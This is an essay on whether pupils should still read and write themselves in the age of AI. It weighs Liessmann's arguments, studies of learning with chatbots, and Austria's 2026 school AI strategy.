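At Lech in September 2026, Liessmann complained that AI undermines people's pride in their own thinking, according to the accounts by News.at, Marte and Burtscher. He apparently did not complain that theses written with AI were bad. This difference matters when defending reading and writing in school. One can argue that pupils should write because writing benefits the person who does it. Better machines don't weaken that argument, because a pupil who uses one still hasn't done the writing. The argument that pupils should write because people write better than machines was already doubtful in 2023, and it becomes harder to believe with each new model.

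Pride is an odd basis for the argument, though, because people are often proud of poor work, and a student may be just as proud of having steered a chatbot towards a good thesis. Liessmann's remark makes more sense if he values pride as a sign that the student managed something difficult and can now defend it. A student who leaves the writing to a chatbot may hand in an equally good thesis without developing the abilities that writing it would have built.

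Unlike a doctoral student, who has chosen to write a thesis, a fourteen-year-old has to be at school. If her teacher makes her write an essay that a program could produce in seconds, he should give her a better reason than the pride she might feel afterwards.

### What reading and writing do for a pupil

One reason for pupils to write is that it shows them what they haven't understood. A pupil may feel sure she knows why Antigone buries her brother against the king's orders, and notice only when she writes it down that she has given two explanations that don't fit together. There is some evidence that writing helps pupils learn. Graham, Kiuhara and MacKay's 2020 meta-analysis of 56 experiments found that pupils who wrote about what they were studying in science, social studies or mathematics learned more. The average gain was useful but modest, at 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move a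 pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. The experiments did not compare pupils' own writing with writing by AI.

Liessmann comes closest to an argument for reading in the chapter that Großmann summarises, where literature matters because it changes a person's character. That would also be a reason to read a machine-written novel if it changed its readers in the same way, so it isn't a reason to read only novels by people. Writing, by contrast, benefits the person who has to find the words.

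Another argument suits the Lech theme, though no statement turned up in which Liessmann makes it. *Unmündigkeit*, Kant's word for immaturity, also means being a legal minor. Kant blamed adults who could use their own understanding but couldn't be bothered. A ten-year-old who has a chatbot write her composition doesn't yet have an ability to neglect. An adult who gives up writing may get rusty and can decide that this is acceptable, but a child who never learns to write can't make that decision. This is probably the best reason for making pupils write, though it is more convincing for ten-year-olds than for eighteen-year-olds.

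### What Liessmann asks of schools

No dated statement turned up in which Liessmann says how schools should deal with AI. His remarks at Lech about universities answer the question only in part. He objects to theses being both written and graded by AI, yet he must think sensible use of AI is possible, since he expects some people to manage it. None of the reports gives an example of such use.

Burtscher, a journalist, thinks people who use AI to speed up research and test counter-arguments remain in charge of their thinking, and that the trouble starts when they accept a result without checking it. That is a reasonable rule for a journalist with decades of experience, but a pupil learning about the French Revolution for the first time has little to check the result against.

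Burtscher also put the conference's question to a chatbot, and its answer is the most precise sentence in a column about thinking for oneself. It replied that assisted thinking begins when people hand over small mental efforts because this seems convenient, quick and often even sensible.

After the Wiener Festwochen, a Vienna arts festival, cancelled an appearance by the American investor Peter Thiel, Liessmann asked where this fear of listening came from. He said he could always listen and then say that he had never heard so much nonsense. According to News.at, he said people have to learn to put up with other positions, even crude and outlandish ones. Bleisch replied that there are positions a debate cannot and need not include.

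Liessmann was talking about a festival, but his advice would also be useful in lessons. A pupil could read an entire speech by someone she can't stand before she answers it. An AI summary would probably leave out the tone and the odd digressions, which are much of what she is meant to put up with.

Liessmann's dislike of being looked after is harder to apply to schools. At the same event, he objected to gender-inclusive language on public broadcasting as a form of supervision with an educational mission, although he would accept it after a democratic decision. That description also fits schools. A teacher who bans chatbots so that pupils will think for themselves is deciding for them, and it would help to know how much of this Liessmann thinks a school may do.

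### Do pupils learn less when they use AI?

The best-known school experiment took place in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. Bastani and colleagues published it in the journal PNAS in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. They worked with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school and randomly assigned whole classes to one of three conditions. In four 90-minute sessions, a teacher first went over a mathematics topic. The pupils then practised with their books and notes, with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4, or with a tutoring version of it. Teachers helped write the tutor's instructions, which included the solutions, common mistakes and a direction to give hints without revealing the answer. Finally, all the pupils took a test without help.

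During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better than the classes with books, and pupils with the tutor did 127 per cent better. On the test, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17 per cent worse than those who never had one, while the tutor's users did about as well as the classes with books. Many pupils had simply asked the ordinary chatbot for the answer, and they didn't realise they had learned less.

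The tutor's instructions prevented most of the harm, so how a school sets up the tool matters. Yet pupils who more than doubled their practice score with the tutor learned no more than pupils with a textbook. A teacher who looks only at the exercises would greatly overestimate how much pupils learn with either version of the tool.

The experiment covered only one school and one subject, and it tested pupils straight after they practised, so it doesn't show what they remembered months later. The ordinary chatbot got only about half of the problems right. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which would help pupils who read the explanations but also makes copying more tempting.

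For writing, people mostly cite *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They divided 54 adults from universities around Boston into three equal groups, which used ChatGPT, a search engine or no tool. Each person wrote three short essays, one per session, while an electrode cap recorded the brain's electrical activity. The researchers found the strongest connections between brain regions in people who wrote unaided, and the weakest in those who used ChatGPT.

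Just after handing in their first essay, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from it, compared with only two people in each of the other groups. The gap narrowed in later sessions, when participants could expect the question.

The title claims more than the experiment shows. Weaker connections during a task may only mean that the task was easier, and a person who uses a calculator presumably also works less hard. Kosmyna and colleagues tested for a lasting effect in a fourth session, in which the ChatGPT users wrote without it and the unaided writers wrote with it. Only 18 people came back, nine from each group. They wrote on topics they had already dealt with, so the effect of the tool is hard to separate from practice and fatigue. None of the participants were schoolchildren.

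Shen and Tamkin's 2026 experiment, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tests learning more directly, although again with adults. In it, 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the developers with AI scored 50 per cent on average and the others 67 per cent. The AI users weren't significantly faster on average. Those who asked the assistant to explain things did much better than those who had it do the work, but the developers chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may simply have been more curious.

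The studies of Turkish pupils and developers provide fairly good evidence that people learn less when they let AI do the exercise. The evidence is much weaker for school essays.

None of this measures Bildung. A pupil who forgets long division has lost a skill but may be no less educated. A pupil can also pass every test without the material ever having meant anything to her, which is roughly what Liessmann means by Unbildung. The Turkish test scores recorded what pupils could do, so anyone who cites them on his behalf is using the sort of evidence he distrusts. If an AI tutor raised scores, he could just as fairly reply that he had not been talking about test scores.

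That makes his claim hard to refute, which is a disadvantage as well as a comfort. Kosmyna and colleagues perhaps came closest to testing it when they asked people whether their essays felt like their own. ChatGPT users felt less ownership than those who had written unaided. The finding is small, but it concerns the pride that Liessmann spoke about.

### Latin, homework and Austria's AI strategy

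Austria's education ministry confirmed in January 2026 that it planned to cut Latin in the upper school from 12 to 8 weekly hours, in favour of AI and democracy. These figures add together the weekly lessons in each of the four upper years, so pupils would have an average of two Latin lessons a week instead of three. I found no later decision showing whether the plan still stands in this form, and no comment on it by Liessmann.

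The plan matters to Liessmann because Latin is part of the humanist Bildung he defends. Translating Latin is also an unusually clear example of work whose product nobody needs, since people have translated Caesar many times and a chatbot can do it again in a second. But a pupil who translates a sentence herself has to work out from the word endings who did what to whom, and few other lessons require such slow reading.

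However, pupils can learn slow reading in other subjects besides Latin. A teacher could have them read a paragraph of the constitution the same way in a democracy lesson, or examine why a language model gave a wrong answer so confidently. Whether the exchange is a loss depends on what happens in the new lessons, which we can't judge from the number of hours.

In September, the education minister, Christoph Wiederkehr of the liberal party NEOS, wanted to discuss changes to grading because, according to surveys, most young people already use chatbots for schoolwork. News.at's *Wiederkehr will wegen KI Leistungsbeurteilung an Schulen anpassen* (2026) reported that a new AI strategy would also cover which tools are allowed and what rules apply in exams. According to Heute's *Hausübungen mit ChatGPT* (2026), the minister wanted to give schools more freedom in how they assess homework.

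The strategy Wiederkehr presented on 6 November settles much less than this. News.at's *Wiederkehr präsentierte KI-Strategie für Schulen* (2026) reports that it contains no legal rules, list of measures or concrete steps. Wiederkehr compared it to the North Star, and teachers decide how to use AI in their lessons. The article mentions no new rule for grading homework, so the September idea seems not to have become a rule yet.

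Wiederkehr's principle for lessons is that pupils should first learn without AI, then about AI and how it works, and only then with it. He called reading, writing and arithmetic indispensable and admitted that this foundation had weakened in some areas. His greatest fear is that people will forget how to learn because AI thinks for them, a warning that Heute's *Minister schlägt Alarm* (2026) put in its headline. He also said that a human must have final responsibility for grades.

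Much of this resembles Liessmann's view that people will need judgement before they can use AI well. The Turkish experiment also supports this order, although its tutor did no measurable harm to pupils who were still learning the topic. But the principle doesn't include a point at which the first stage ends. A ten-year-old and a sixteen-year-old are both still learning to write, and if each teacher decides alone, a pupil may have to put the chatbot away in one lesson and use it in the next.

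The Austrian Economic Chamber, WKÖ (2026), complained on the same day that the strategy lacks timetables, a traceable budget and goals that anyone can check. It also wants clear competence targets and a bigger role for vocational schools. The complaint about the budget is hard to dispute. Competence targets would bring back the kind of planning that Liessmann has attacked since 2014, but without any targets it will be hard to tell whether the strategy has achieved anything. Wiederkehr wants to judge the strategy by whether learning improves or deepens.

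From spring 2027, teachers will have a contact point for questions such as whether an application is suitable. From the summer semester, the ministry's marketplace for learning apps will offer AI applications that have passed a check. Given what happened in Turkey, it would be worth checking whether these applications give pupils the answer.

### Kirchschläger, Precht and Wampfler

Peter G. Kirchschläger wants to keep AI out of the classroom altogether. Kromp presents this demand as a consequence of Kirchschläger's warnings about technology companies. If those warnings are his main reason, experiments on learning hardly affect his argument, because even an excellent AI tutor would tie children to a company he distrusts. The argument would not apply in the same way to a program that a school runs on its own computers.

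An AI-free classroom also doesn't stop pupils from using AI at home. News.at refers to studies in which nearly all pupils from secondary level upwards use AI for school. Those who never discuss it with a teacher will go on using it at home, probably in the way that did the damage in Turkey. But the classroom could be the one place where everybody knows that pupils wrote their texts themselves, which is an advantage.

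Richard David Precht, one of the popular education experts Liessmann attacked in 2014, now shares some of his worries. In his new book, Precht asks how AI is abolishing culture. Sichrovsky's interview with him, *Richard David Precht über KI* (2026), ran under a headline predicting that we will become completely stupid. According to News.at's *Philosoph Precht* (2026), he said in Passau on 10 November that children who grow up with a source that answers all their questions will eventually stop developing real curiosity, because curiosity exists precisely where many questions have no answer.

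As a claim about children, this is doubtful. In 2009, Frazier, Gelman and Wellman studied how pre-school children react to adults' responses to their "how" and "why" questions. Children who got an explanation tended to ask a further question, while those who got none tended to repeat their question or make up an explanation themselves. A good answer can therefore encourage curiosity, at least in a conversation with an adult, and many children have no adult at home who can explain why the sky is blue.

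Precht is more persuasive about questions that have no settled answer. A child who asks a chatbot whether it is ever right to lie will get several neat paragraphs, and may conclude that the question has been settled. Liessmann wants lessons to have room for such questions. A teacher can leave one open until the next week. A chatbot could do this too if instructed to, but most products answer at once.

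The Swiss teacher Philippe Wampfler separates tasks that pupils must do without AI from those for which they are meant to use it. He puts homework in the second group because he thinks it should still make sense if a pupil uses ChatGPT. Sometimes he has AI generate a discussion and has his pupils examine whether it is well structured and where the argument is weak.

In this exercise, pupils take apart the formulaic school text and practise the checking that Burtscher recommends. It gets harder as the models improve, because a pupil who has written few arguments of her own may find nothing wrong with a smooth one. Even the trainee teachers in Graz gave ChatGPT's flawed discussion a good mark. Wampfler's two kinds of task therefore depend on each other, and pupils probably need to write a good deal unaided before they can criticise a machine's writing.

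If teachers want to be sure that pupils do this writing themselves, Wampfler says, they have to make time for it in class. *Künstliche Intelligenz und der Bildungsauftrag von Schulen* (2026), a German-language paper on AI and the task of schools, reports growing calls for an entirely new culture of tasks and assessment. Even a traditional essay takes up a lesson or two once it can no longer be homework. Schools have to take that time from something else on the timetable, and the ministry's strategy does not specify what.
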